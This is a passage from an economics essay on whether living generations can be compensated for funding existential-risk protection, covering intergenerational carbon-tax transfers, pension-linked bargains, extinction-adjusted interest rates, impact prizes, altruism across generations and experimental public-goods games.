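The limit begins to matter for very large programmes. At Jones's original figure of 15.8 per cent of output, the world would spend about $19 trillion a year on safety for ten years. If consumption stayed at $90 trillion, all of that money would have to come from investment. The capital stock would then shrink by about a fifth over the decade instead of growing by a fifth. This estimate ignores the output that would be lost because there was less capital.

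Adding the value of 10¹⁶ future lives to Jones's model raises the best level of spending to 96 per cent of income or more. No payment could compensate people for that, because the programme would use up almost all the goods they could be paid with. Even if the world stopped all investment, it could spend only about a quarter of its output on safety without cutting consumption, and it could not keep that up as its equipment wore out. Some programmes would therefore be worth their cost to a large enough future population, but living people could carry them out only at a sacrifice.

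### Simulations of a carbon tax that benefits everyone

Climate economists have calculated how to compensate every generation. In *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win*, Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues (2021) looked for the carbon tax that gives all present and future generations the largest equal percentage gain in welfare. If climate damage is at the high end of estimates, the best tax starts at $70 and rises by 1.5 per cent a year. It makes every generation almost 5 per cent better off, but requires large transfers between generations.

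Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues later divided the world into 18 regions in *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* (2021, revised 2023). Each region has 80 overlapping generations who care only about themselves, so nobody in the model pays out of concern for descendants. In the high-damage case, climate change reduces world output in 2100 by about 14 per cent if governments do nothing. A carbon tax of $87.50, rising by 1.4 per cent a year, cuts the loss to about 9 per cent. With the right transfers, everyone in every region and generation gains the equivalent of a 4.3 per cent rise in annual consumption.

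The transfers are far larger than the gain. Present and near-term generations in Russia, Eastern Europe and former Soviet Central Asia receive transfers worth about 15 per cent of their consumption, because their industries rely heavily on fossil fuels. Indians born after 2200 pay net taxes of about 40 per cent of their lifetime consumption, but they still gain because climate change hurts India more than any other region. Long-run generations in the United States and China pay almost 15 per cent.

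Kotlikoff and colleagues also tried limiting each generation's net tax to 10 per cent of its lifetime consumption. Most people then gain 4.0 per cent instead of 4.3 per cent, and people whose tax reaches the limit gain more. So a policy that benefits everyone doesn't need the most extreme transfers. If the present generation only breaks even, each future generation gains 7.7 per cent. Waiting 20 years to start the policy cuts the original gain from 4.3 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

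One proposal is for an institution such as the International Monetary Fund to issue green bonds to fund the early payments, and later collect taxes to service the debt. Its proponents acknowledge that later people might refuse to pay once the danger has passed.

In the model, future Indians can afford high taxes because climate policy gives them a cooler climate, which raises their incomes. Protection from extinction often lacks this advantage. A programme that removes a small risk of extinction will most likely add nothing to later people's incomes, so they would have to pay the debt from income they would have had anyway, even though they may have benefited from the lower risk. It is therefore much easier to imagine them paying a debt of 0.5 per cent of income than one of 40 per cent.

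### Lawlor's objections

Lawlor denies that economic theory alone can show that climate policy requires no sacrifice. He thinks one must also look at which goods are available, how people react to losses and what happens when governments cut investment.

People often demand more to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it. Lawlor gives the example of someone who has just bought a house for £350,000, the most she was willing to pay. If the government then wanted to demolish it for a railway, she would probably ask for more than £350,000, even ignoring legal fees and taxes. Compensation that satisfies people can therefore cost more than the measured loss. This problem is small for a vaccine programme, which takes only money from each taxpayer. It is more serious for a ban on a technology that people already use or that they expect will lengthen their lives.

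Lawlor also doubts that there would be enough good things to buy. Cutting emissions could mean less energy and less travel, and extra income is of little use if the economy can't produce attractive substitutes. This objection is weaker for protection from most extinction risks. Building telescopes or monitoring wastewater for new pathogens uses workers and equipment, but it doesn't require the whole economy to give up its main source of energy.

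His objection to borrowing applies in full. Governments can take on only so much debt, so a government that borrows $40 billion for safety can borrow $40 billion less for hospitals or schools that its own voters would use. A selfish generation would use all of its borrowing capacity for itself.

Lawlor's strongest objection is that cutting investment hurts people alive now, who are supposed to benefit from the cuts. Neglected roads damage cars within a few years, and putting off repairs for two or three years more than doubles their cost. Governments usually assess projects over a few decades. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a benefit of $1 in 60 years counts for about 5 cents today. Lawlor concludes that it may be impossible to find an ordinary investment that helps future generations without helping anyone now alive.

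Broome and Foley need only some of a project's benefit to arrive after present people have died, so that present people lose less than its full value when they cancel it. But the amount they can gain this way is often small. Suppose that $1 of investment would earn 5 cents a year forever, and that living people would collect this income for 40 years and then leave the asset to their heirs. If they discount at 5 per cent, the income they would collect is worth 86 cents to them today, so spending the dollar on themselves instead leaves them only 14 cents better off. To gain $60 billion, they would have to cancel about $430 billion of investment. With a return and discount rate of 2 per cent, they would gain 45 cents per dollar and would need to cancel about $130 billion.

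Either amount is small beside the $30 trillion the world invests each year, so a modest programme remains affordable. For a large programme, Lawlor's objection considerably lowers the limit on payment. The higher the return on investment, the more later people give up for each dollar that reaches people alive today. It also matters which projects a government cuts, since cutting urgent road repairs, for example, would be a bad way to save money. Broome and Foley rely on higher interest rates to make the cuts, which removes the private projects with the lowest returns.

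Broome and Foley's plan also assumes that everyone with the power to block a policy has to gain from it. They published a new version of the plan with the Global Challenges Foundation in *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley, 2022). In a reply in the same publication, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius points out that large reforms such as universal suffrage did not have unanimous support. He thinks a reform needs only enough powerful people and organisations on its side. National governments can also threaten fossil-fuel companies with nationalisation or hostile laws, which lowers the price of buying them out. If he is right, a safety programme may need to pay less than the total losses of everyone who would rather not have it.

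### Debts that only survivors can repay

The forum question about bonds for existential risk sets aside the possibility that lenders won't get their money back. Even if every later government is honest, a lender gets nothing if humanity goes extinct. (She or her heirs would also have no use for the money, but she would have given up consumption that she could have enjoyed before the end.)

Suppose a lender would want a return of r a year if survival were certain, and the chance of extinction in any year is h. An interest rate of i gives her the same expected repayment if

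(1 − h)(1 + i) = 1 + r

For small numbers, i is roughly r + h. The table shows the effect when r is 2 per cent.

| Risk of extinction over a century | Annual interest rate | Owed after 100 years for each $1 borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | $7.20 |
| 1 in 6 | 2.19% | $8.70 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.71% | $14.50 |
| 63% (1% a year) | 3.03% | $19.80 |

The people who survive have to pay more, to make up for the cases in which nobody is left to pay. If the risk over the coming century is one in six, as Ord estimates, they owe a fifth more than if survival were certain, which would not rule out a trade. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, they owe nearly three times as much after a century as they would if survival were certain, and later generations would find long debts harder to bear.

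Factories and forests would be as worthless as a safety bond after extinction. A lender comparing the bond with shares in a factory therefore has no reason to demand a higher return on the bond because of extinction risk. That risk makes people less willing to save in any form, which raises interest rates generally. Broome and Foley's bank would need to offer higher interest than other borrowers only to compensate for other risks, such as a member country withdrawing.

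A successful safety programme would lower h, and with it the interest rate. If it halved a risk of one in six per century, the rate in the table would fall from 2.19 to 2.09 per cent. This effect would be hard to detect, because long-term interest rates often move by a tenth of a percentage point within a week for other reasons. The rate would also fall only if savers had noticed the danger and believed the programme worked.

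### What owners of long-lived assets can collect

Lower interest rates raise the price of anything that will produce income for a long time, which gives living people another way to collect from later people without a treaty or a tax. In Broome's example, a forester is deciding whether to plant oaks or redwoods that nobody will fell for centuries. She plans to sell the forest in her lifetime, so she cares what the next owner will pay for young trees. That price depends on what the next owner expects to get from the one after, and so on until someone sells the timber. The forester can therefore receive money because people she will never meet will want wood.

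The forester has a similar reason to care about extinction, because her trees are worth more if somebody is likely to be there to buy the timber. A rise in the price of her forest benefits her at once, but she can use it to consume more only if somebody younger pays the higher price. In the model in Karp and Rezai's *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy with Overlapping Generations* (2014), the old own an asset whose price rises as soon as the government introduces a tax that will improve the environment. The old gain, while the young lose because the tax lowers their real wages. The old can give the young part of their gain, so that both are better off. Karp and Rezai conclude that the main conflict is between the generations alive when the policy begins, rather than between the living and the unborn.

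However, earlier people receive little of the value of the distant future through asset prices. If an asset produces a constant income for ever and the interest rate is r, the fraction of its price that comes from income after year T is 1/(1 + r)ᵀ. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, only about 2 per cent of the price comes from income after year 100. The fraction is 14 per cent at 2 per cent interest and 37 per cent at 1 per cent interest.

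We can use the earlier figures to estimate what this would be worth. Suppose that all the world's capital, worth $480 trillion, is priced like this asset at an interest rate of 4 per cent. About a fifth of its value, or $100 trillion, then comes from income after year 40, when many of today's owners will have died. A programme that raised humanity's chance of surviving by 0.1 percentage points would add about $100 billion to that part of the price, but only about $10 billion to the part that comes from income after year 100. These are useful sums for a programme that costs a few hundred billion dollars, but they would be spread over every owner in the world. A pension fund that owned a thousandth of the capital would gain about $100 million from the income after year 40. The fund might support a tax to pay for the programme, but it would not pay for the programme alone.

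The price of an asset also leaves out most of what later people gain by surviving. People in 2300 will pay for timber, and the forester's price can include some of that money. It can't include what those people would pay for their own lives, because nobody alive today owns those lives or can sell them. Present owners also don't own later people's wages, or the income from machines that later people will buy with their own money.

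Prices that cross generations also depend on guesses. When tourists in Europe buy souvenirs from China, a chain of shops, importers and exporters connects them with the manufacturer. If they stop buying a souvenir, orders fall and the manufacturer finds out. Today's forester can't get this kind of information from the customers of 2300. She has to guess what the next owner will expect a later owner to expect, and all of them may be wrong about whether people will prefer oak or redwood. Broome therefore says that markets can be efficient between generations only relative to what present people expect later people to want.

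With extinction, owners also have to judge how likely it is and how much a programme would reduce the risk. If they think the risk is negligible, removing it will hardly raise the price of a forest, even if the people who later buy the timber benefit greatly.

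## Why later generations might not keep the bargain

In the example of P, Q and R, everyone gains because Q gives P 8 units of goods now and R gives Q 9 units decades later. But by the time R's turn comes, P has already paid for prevention, so R is safe whether he pays or not, and refusing saves him 9 units. If Q expects him to refuse, she will keep her 8 units, and P will not spend 10 units on safety that P values at only 4. R then suffers the catastrophe, although he would have been willing to pay 9 units to avoid it.

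Q breaks even if there is an 89 per cent chance that R will pay her the 9 units. If the chance is only 50 per cent, R would have to owe her 16 units for her to break even, which gives him a stronger reason to refuse.

Members of companies and clubs also pay for things that later members will enjoy, and Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, explains how they get their money back. Like Broome's forester, shareholders can recover the cost of a long-lived investment when they sell, and people who buy no shares get none of the profits. A country club cannot keep some members off a new golf course, but newcomers have to buy a membership to use it. Later generations buy nothing from earlier ones, and nobody can take survival away from those who refuse to pay for it. Rangel thinks a version of Coase's result would apply to generations, so that the trade would still take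 place if earlier and later people could bargain face to face and sign binding contracts, but people cannot sign a contract before they are born.

### Leaving the debt to someone else

R may also hope that someone else will pay. Prevention that protects him also protects his grandchildren, who will probably be richer. If he owes Q a debt, he can pass it on by borrowing from the next generation. A generation that pays off the debt bears the whole cost and frees every later generation from it, so paying it off is itself a public good, and each generation has a reason to leave it to others.

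Passing the debt on fails if the debt grows faster than the economy, because it will eventually exceed what any generation is willing to repay. People who might lend just before that point can see that they won't be repaid, so they don't lend. The generation before them then has nobody to borrow from and must either tax itself or default. If everyone expects it to default, the generation before it can't borrow either, and so on back to Q.

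A chain of pensions leaves less room for free-riding than a joint debt owed by all later generations. Only people working when Q is old can support her, so they cannot claim that someone born a century later should support her instead.

### Cooperation without a court

Economists have studied the simplest form of this problem since Samuelson (1958), in *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, asked how people could provide for old age if they could store nothing. In the model, as Lee (2019) describes it in *Samuelson’s Contributions to Population Theory and Overlapping Generations in Economics*, people start work at about twenty, work for about forty-five years and then live for fifteen years in retirement. They cannot store food or build houses and machines, so they can move income into old age only through loans or transfers. Loans help little, because a worker who wants goods in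 retirement has to lend to someone younger, and younger workers want to save for their own retirement too.

According to Banyár's Hungarian article on the origins of pensions, *A modern nyugdíjrendszer kialakulásának két története* (2014), Samuelson concluded that people in such an economy need a social contract of the kind Hobbes and Rousseau described. That does not explain why the young would honour the contract.

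The economist Peter Hammond offered an answer in 1975 with his "Pension Game", which Rangel summarises. Each person lives for two periods, has goods only when young, and cannot save them. Suppose supporting the old lowers a young person's wellbeing by 4 units, and receiving support in old age raises it by 10. Everyone follows the rule of supporting the old unless the old broke this rule when they were young.

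| What Q does when young | Cost when young | Support when old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports P | −4 | +10 | +6 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if Q cares nothing for P, giving support is her best choice as long as the support she expects to receive is worth more to her than the support she gives.

R must also be willing to punish Q if she refuses. By refusing to support her, he saves 4 units, and the rule still entitles him to support in his own old age, so he ends up with 10 units instead of 6. If he supported her out of pity, he would break the rule and lose his own support. Selfish people therefore have an incentive to punish, and only the generation that broke the rule suffers. But if people expect that nobody will support anyone, refusing is also everyone's best choice, so the game does not guarantee that cooperation will start.

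Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, applied similar reasoning to organisations that outlive their members. Members choose how hard to work, and output depends on their combined effort. Those about to retire have no reason to work hard, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Younger members do have a reason if their colleagues will stop cooperating with anyone who slacks. Cremer showed that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, found that people can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and the periods when they overlap are long enough.

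Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*, challenge such rules by arguing that if people's beliefs are rational, any later generation in the same situation as the first must do as well as the first did. Suppose that Q refuses to support P and then proposes a fresh start, in which R and everyone after him will support the old. R faces the same choice as the young people who began the original scheme. If it made sense for them to support the old, it makes sense for him too, and Q escapes punishment. The rule therefore works only if people refuse to restart the scheme after a default.

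### Tying investment in the future to pensions

In these games, people help others who are alive at the same time. Rangel asked whether selfish people would also pay for things that benefit only later generations. He calls these forward goods, and his examples include education and a clean environment. Backward goods, such as pensions, benefit the old. In his model, people are young, then middle-aged, then old, and the middle-aged decide how much to spend on each kind of good.

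If generations decide only how much to spend on forward goods, they spend nothing. Later generations can't reward or punish earlier ones by spending more or less on forward goods, because that money only helps people born later still. Pensions give later generations something to withhold. Suppose the young support the old only if the old supported their own parents' generation and invested enough in the future. In the example, the pension scheme leaves each generation 6 units better off, so each would give up anything less than 6 units for the future to keep its pension.

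Rangel's general condition, which must hold for every generation, is

V(w − b − f) + B(b) ≥ V(w) + B(0)

Here w is a person's lifetime wealth, b is what each generation spends on the old, and f is what it spends on the future. V is her wellbeing from her own consumption, and B is her wellbeing from support in old age. The left side is her wellbeing if everyone follows the rule, and the right side is her wellbeing if she spends nothing on the old or the future and gets no support.

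This condition does not depend on how much f is worth to later people, so Bostrom's vast sums would make the trade more valuable but no easier to enforce. If the cost is the same, protection for 10¹⁶ people is no easier to sustain than protection for one generation. Rangel points out that a cheap investment is therefore more likely to get funding than an expensive one with a larger net benefit. He also allows for uncertain benefits, long delays and many generations of beneficiaries, and none of these changes how much people can be induced to spend.

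Rangel then replaced the single decision-maker with voters. People live for nine decades: two as children, five as workers and two as retirees. Each of the seven adult age groups has one vote. People in their eighties always vote against a tax to help the future, since they have no later pension to lose. The tax can still pass if the four groups from their forties to their seventies support it. They will do so if they believe that later voters will end their pensions if the tax fails, and if their share of the tax is less than what they expect to receive from the pension scheme minus what they still have to pay in.

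Rangel cites Henning Bohn's 1998 calculation that the pension scheme in the United States has a positive net value for voters at or above the median age and a negative one for young voters. An older electorate can therefore be better for later generations, because more voters have a pension to lose.

Suppose an American in her forties expects to receive $50,000 more from her pension than she still has to pay in. The $400 billion safety programme that Shulman and Thornley proposed would cost about $1,200 per American. If she believed her pension depended on the programme, she would vote for it even if she gained nothing from the safety itself. So the incentive could be large enough to win support for a modest programme, but voters may not believe their pensions depend on it. Rangel admits that people don't seem to link pensions with the environment in public debate, and thinks the exchange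 is easier to see within a family.

He suggests two ways to create the link by law. A constitution could require some spending on the future for every dollar spent on the elderly, or legislators could debate and vote on the two as a package.

Guaranteed pensions have the opposite effect. Suppose the constitution guarantees half the support in the example, and this half costs the young 2 units and is worth 6 to the old. A generation that neglects the future still comes out 4 units ahead, so the threat of losing the rest can get it to give up at most 2 units for the future instead of 6. If the constitution guarantees the whole pension, selfish people give up nothing. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *The gerontocracy strikes again* (2025) describes a German reform that keeps the benchmark pension at 48 per cent of average income until 2031. A worker who fully trusted such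 a guarantee would lose nothing by neglecting later generations.

### The climate-pension bargain

*The Climate-Pension Deal* (von Below, Dennig and Jaakkola, 2016) calculates what such a bargain would look like for climate change. People in its model live for two 25-year periods, working in the first and retired in the second. The numbers come mostly from DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the climate and the economy.

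The bargain grows one generation at a time. The old and the young first agree to cut emissions, and the young pay the old just enough to leave them as well off as they would be without a deal. The young keep the rest of the gain. The next generation then joins, and the three agree on deeper cuts. The first two generations are as well off as under the earlier deal, and the new generation gets whatever gain is left. Von Below and colleagues repeat this until the bargain covers 11 generations.

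The resulting carbon tax starts at $232 per tonne of carbon, or about $63 per tonne of carbon dioxide. That is roughly twice the $111 the model gives when it discounts later generations' wellbeing at a rate based on market interest rates, and far below the $1,010 it gives when every generation counts equally. Without any transfers, the $111 tax would cost the first old generation the equivalent of 0.1 per cent of its consumption. Nobody loses under the bargain, and the pensions never exceed 2 per cent of GDP. For the first century the young could pay them entirely out of their share of the carbon-tax revenue. After that they would need to give up less than 1 per cent of their income.

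Most of the gains go to people in the distant future. Von Below and colleagues suggest that these people will be less likely to stop paying because they have benefited so much. Gratitude might have that effect, but a selfish person wouldn't pay for a benefit she already has. The 11th generation pays a pension and receives none, so if it is selfish it will refuse. The 10th generation can then expect no pension, so it has no reason to pay one either. The bargain unravels unless new generations keep joining or something else holds people to it.

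Von Below and colleagues recognise that today's young people might hesitate if they expected their successors to change the deal. They leave enforcement out of their model, but point out that pensions are very hard to repeal in rich countries even though fewer than a third of people receive them. *Self-Enforcing Intergenerational Social Contract as a Source of Pareto Improvement* (2016) describes a contract meant to hold without outside enforcement, in which workers put part of their wages into reducing pollution and the next generation tops up their income from capital when they are old.

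Pensions are hard to repeal, which helps the climate-pension bargain but weakens Rangel's mechanism. Q will pay P if she is confident that nobody can cut her own pension later. But in Rangel's mechanism, selfish voters invest in the future only if they believe that later voters would otherwise cut their pensions, and this threat is hard to believe if pensions survive every attempt at reform.

Settling the condition at the start might get around this. A single law could fund a safety programme, raise P's pension and promise Q the same increase when she retires. P would not get the increase without the programme, and Q could rely on a promise as hard to repeal as any other pension. Q's pension would no longer depend on anything she does, so the next programme would need a new law of the same kind.

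A generation that could bind its successors could also raise its own pension and skip the programme. Rangel (2005), in *How to Protect Future Generations Using Tax-Base Restrictions*, studied whether limits on what governments may tax could protect later generations from such expropriation.

### Whether the link can protect against extinction

Anyone can look up whether a generation paid its pensions, but it is much harder to tell whether that generation made the world safer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, note that the threat of punishment is powerful in small groups whose members can observe one another accurately, and that large groups have less information about past behaviour. With extinction, survival is almost no evidence that a prevention programme worked. Suppose R thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Q's programme cut the risk of catastrophe over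 a decade from 1.85 to 1.75 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance that it did nothing. If the decade passes safely, R should raise his estimate that the programme worked to about 50.03 per cent.

R could instead reward the effort. Auditors can count telescopes and check whether a laboratory follows safety rules. But if Q must spend a certain sum to keep her pension, she has no selfish reason to spend it well, and she may label something she wanted anyway as a safety measure. The link is therefore more promising for asteroid searches, which experts can judge in advance, than for research whose value they dispute.

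R also needs to know a lot of history. If Q refused to support P, she may have been breaking the rule or properly punishing P for breaking it. To tell which, R has to know whether P broke the rule, which may depend on how P's parents behaved, and so on. Rangel cites Venkataraman Bhaskar's result that if people can see the actions of only a fixed number of predecessors, cooperation collapses in this type of game (unless people choose partly at random). Written records can solve this problem for pensions, but records of safety work would also have to show whether each generation did enough by the standards of its time.

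Cooperation is impossible if everybody knows which generation will be the last. Nobody will support that generation in old age, so it has no reason to support the one before, which then has no reason to support its predecessor, and so on back to the present. In *The Limits to Altruism*, Povey gives the same argument for two people who play a prisoners' dilemma a fixed number of times. In each round, each player can give something up to benefit the other. Both refuse in the final round, so they refuse in every earlier round.

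The Earth will not stay habitable for ever, but it is hard to believe that this would already lead workers to stop supporting the old. They would have to reason back through a billion years, or more than 30 million generations. Povey notes that real people systematically depart from what this theory predicts for selfish and perfectly rational players.

A constant risk of extinction does less damage, since no generation knows that it is the last. Let h be the chance that extinction comes before R can support Q. In the example, Q will support P and give up s units for safety if

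(1 − h) × 10 ≥ 4 + s

The table assumes that 30 years pass between the support Q gives and the support she receives.

| Risk of extinction | Chance that nobody is left to support Q | Most that Q will give up for safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 units |
| One in six over a century | 5% | 5.5 units |
| 1% a year | 26% | 3.4 units |
| 3% a year | 60% | 0 |

At Ord's estimate of one in six, the link loses less than a tenth of its strength. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, it loses over 40 per cent, although a world that dangerous has more need of safety. An uncertain end date also makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* concludes that it is not a satisfactory escape from this kind of unravelling, because repeated games have many possible outcomes. In one of those outcomes, everyone still refuses.

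Adding beneficiaries doesn't strengthen the link either. Suppose a programme would protect the next thousand generations, and each would pay 30 units for it. Together they would pay 30,000 units, but Q can lose only the support that R would give her, so even with no risk of extinction she will give up at most 6 units. R could offer her more on behalf of the others only if he expected the next generation to repay him, and each generation after that would need the same confidence in its successor.

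### Rewards after the fact

Prizes might avoid the need to reform pensions. A fund could promise to pay in 2050 for whatever work has done most to reduce existential risk by then. People who need money sooner could sell certificates of impact, which are tradeable claims to the credit for a piece of good work. An investor buys a certificate from a researcher today and hopes to sell it in 2050 to a foundation or government that wants to reward the research. The investor bears the risk, and the final buyer can use what people have learned by then about which work was useful.

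This works only if investors believe the promise. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, a guaranteed payment of $1 billion in 2050 is worth about $390 million in 2026. If investors think there is only a 50 per cent chance that the buyer will pay, they will offer at most $195 million for the promise. A guaranteed payment of $1 billion in 2300 would be worth only about $21,500 today.

Prizes for preventing extinction could also encourage dangerous work. Suppose a project has a 90 per cent chance of making the world safer and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Investors can sell their certificates at a high price if it succeeds, but if it fails, they die along with people who took no part, and nobody is left to fine them. The final buyer sees only the success and may pay too much for it. To avoid this, the judges would have to deduct for the risk the project took, using estimates made before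 anyone knew the result. Relying on those estimates would bring back much of the uncertainty that waiting until 2050 was supposed to remove.

A selfish government in 2050 would have the same reason as R to refuse to pay, because the work would already be done. It might pay anyway if it wanted more safety work after 2050. Researchers and investors would be watching how it treated earlier work, and if it refused to pay, they would not believe its next promise. Its reason to pay for past work would therefore be about as strong as its wish for future work, and a government that thought the danger had passed would have little reason to pay.

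A government could make the promise harder to break by issuing bonds to the prize fund, so that breaking it would mean defaulting on the national debt. Rangel mentions the repayment of public debt as another backward good, since each generation of savers needs the next to honour the debt. Default would hurt living bondholders and make later borrowing more expensive. But this protects the prize only if the bonds look like any other government debt. If a later government can cancel them without alarming other lenders, it loses little by doing so.

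The most credible funder would set the money aside now, in a trust whose managers can spend it only on prizes. Researchers would have to trust the managers' judgement, but they wouldn't depend on the generosity of people in 2050. People alive today would still provide the money, and later people would share the cost only if the money came out of investment rather than consumption.

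## Altruism and representation in place of payment

Parents care about their children and spend a great deal on them, even when the children will never repay them. People might protect later generations for the same reason, without needing payment. How much protection they would provide depends on how strongly they care about those generations and how far into the future their concern extends.

### Concern passed from parent to child

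Suppose that each generation gives the next one's welfare a weight of a, which is less than 1, and gives its own consumption a weight of 1. The children's welfare includes their concern for their own children, so the parents care about their grandchildren through their children. If uₙ is what generation n gets from its own consumption and Uₙ is its total welfare, then

U₀ = u₀ + aU₁ = u₀ + au₁ + a²u₂ + a³u₃ + …

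Generation n receives a weight of aⁿ, even if nobody alive today ever thinks about it. The table assumes 30 years per generation.

| Generation | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Grandchildren | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 10th (300 years) | 0.001 | 0.35 |
| 50th (1,500 years) | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.005 |
| 100th (3,000 years) | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 38,000 |
| All later generations together | 1 | 9 |

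The last row is the sum of the whole series, a/(1 − a). Parents with a weight of 0.5 care about everyone who will ever live after them as much as they care about themselves, which at most doubles what they would pay to prevent extinction. Jones assumed a similarly modest altruism, in which people value one future population the size of today's. With a weight of 0.9, the whole future counts as nine generations. At 8 billion people per generation, that is equivalent to 72 billion lives, compared with 10¹⁶ in Bostrom's estimate. The chain would give the future as much weight as 10¹⁶ lives only if a were about 0.9999992.

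Economists have built this chain into standard models. Robert Barro argued in 1974 that if parents care about their children's welfare in this way and leave them bequests, a family acts like one person who lives for ever. When the government borrows to make the parents richer at their children's expense, the parents save the money and leave it to the children. Gary Becker and Barro extended the idea to parents who also choose how many children to have. If Barro is right, such parents would also pass on any goods that pensions and bonds transferred to them from later people. These payments would therefore not make them better off, and would work best on people who care least about later generations.

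In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) examine how families that care about their descendants respond to the risks of individual death and human extinction. In each year, a person dies with probability m, and humanity goes extinct with probability M. A selfish person gives what happens in year t a weight of (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ, since either event would end her life. For a family that replaces everyone who dies and values all its generations equally, the weight is (1 − M)ᵗ, because having children protects the family's future against individual deaths but not against extinction.

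If m is 1 per cent and M is 0.1 per cent, a selfish person gives a benefit 100 years away a weight of 33 per cent, and the family gives it 90 per cent. For a benefit 1,000 years away, the weights are about 0.002 per cent and 37 per cent. If M rises to 1 per cent, the family's weight on a benefit 100 years away falls to 37 per cent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a danger of extinction become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it.

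This is true of some safety measures but not all. Cutting this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points gains the family one expected year if M is always 0.1 per cent, but only a tenth of a year if M is always 1 per cent. Removing all of this year's risk gains one expected year in both cases, as in Thorstad's model. So the paradox depends on how much harder it is to remove a large risk than a small one.

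Growiec and Prettner also consider concern based on shared genes, and reduce the weight on each new generation by about half because a child carries half of each parent's genes. But this halving applies to each descendant separately. Someone with two children and four grandchildren has the same total genetic stake in both generations (2 × ½ and 4 × ¼), and extinction would threaten all of them together. Shared genes therefore do not explain why people would care less about a more distant generation as a whole. People do seem to care less, though. In *Discounting Beyond Death*, Voorintholt surveyed 138 people online about future generations' standard of life and found that they valued later generations' welfare less.

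### Concern for humanity's survival

People can also want humanity to survive without thinking of their own descendants. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh mentions citizens who talk about being good ancestors and artists who imagine others building on their ideas. People without children can share this concern. But it may not grow with the number of people saved. Someone who wants human history to continue might want this almost as much if it will last 10,000 years as if it will last a billion.

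In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, participants thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction. But most did not share Parfit's view that a catastrophe killing everyone is far worse than one leaving a few survivors. More people agreed with him when prompted to think about the long-term consequences, so people may care little about the distant future partly because they do not think of it.

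People can agree that extinction is bad without paying anything, so this study does not show how much they would pay to prevent it. A survey that asked them for a sum would also have to separate their concern for later people from the value they place on their own safety. It could do this by asking about a danger 200 years away, or about refuges that would save almost nobody alive today.

Shulman and Thornley use the example of paying $5 a year for refuges. Suppose that this money, spent over a decade, would raise humanity's chance of surviving by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who would pay at most $50 for that values humanity's survival, apart from her own life, at $50,000. By the same method, an American values her own life at $7 million or more. Her concern for humanity could then be enough to fund refuges, but it would add less than 1 per cent to what she would pay for a measure that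 also protected her.

People who want to reduce the danger may also spend their money badly. Elga et al. (2025) asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several disasters to give everyone the best chance of surviving them all. The best division depends on how likely each disaster is and how much the money would reduce its probability. In one example, participants' average choices differed from the best division.

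### The climate game

Experiments can show whether people give up real money for others in the future. In *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) gave players in groups of six €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, which funded advertising about climate change. If the group paid in at least €120, each player received a further €45. If it paid in less, the players had a 90 per cent chance of losing that bonus.

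Players in some groups would receive the bonus the next day, and players in others seven weeks later. In the remaining groups, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would mostly benefit later generations.

In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues repeated the game with 180 people at an Australian university, using the same sums in dollars. They left out the seven-week delay and added a version in which players read three short texts during the game. The texts reminded players that they would die, that later generations are at their mercy, and that soldiers in the Second World War had made sacrifices for people alive today. The results for the original game come from the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013).

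| Use of the bonus | Original game: groups reaching the target | Average paid in per group | Australian game: groups reaching the target | Average paid in per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 | 9 of 10 | $117 |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 | – | – |
| Trees | 0 of 11 | €57 | 2 of 10 | $77 |
| Trees, with the three texts | – | – | 7 of 10 | $105 |

When the bonus is cash, a player who pays her fair share of €20 ends up with €65 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, she can expect about €44.50. When the bonus goes to trees, she ends up with €20 if she pays her share and €40 if she pays nothing, so a selfish player would pay nothing. In the original game, players in the tree groups still paid about €9.50 each, which was almost a quarter of their money but less than half of what the target required. Some of them may have been paying for the advertising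 rather than the trees.

The texts had a large effect in the Australian game, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each version had only ten groups. Two of the texts told players that they had a responsibility to future generations, so players could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. Even in these groups, selfish choices became more common over the ten rounds, which is a concern because a safety programme would need support for decades.

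### Leaving a resource for the next group

The climate game does not include the later beneficiaries as players. *Cooperating with the future*, a 2014 paper by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, describes a game with successive generations of real players. In each generation, five people share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If together they take no more than 50, the pool refills for the next group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each generation, there is an 80 per cent chance that the game continues.

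Hauser and colleagues started 20 games in which each player decided how much to take from a shared pool. Although 68 per cent of players took 10 units or fewer, only four of the 20 pools survived the first generation, and no group in the fourth generation received a full pool. In another 20 games, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and all five players received the median amount. All 20 of these pools lasted until their games ended.

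Voting helped because a few greedy players could no longer empty the pool. If 68 per cent of people are willing to hold back, a random group of five has only a 15 per cent chance of being unanimously willing, but an 81 per cent chance of having a willing majority. Voting also raised the share who held back to 88 per cent, probably because people no longer had to worry that others would take advantage of them. At that rate, 99 per cent of groups would have a majority for holding back.

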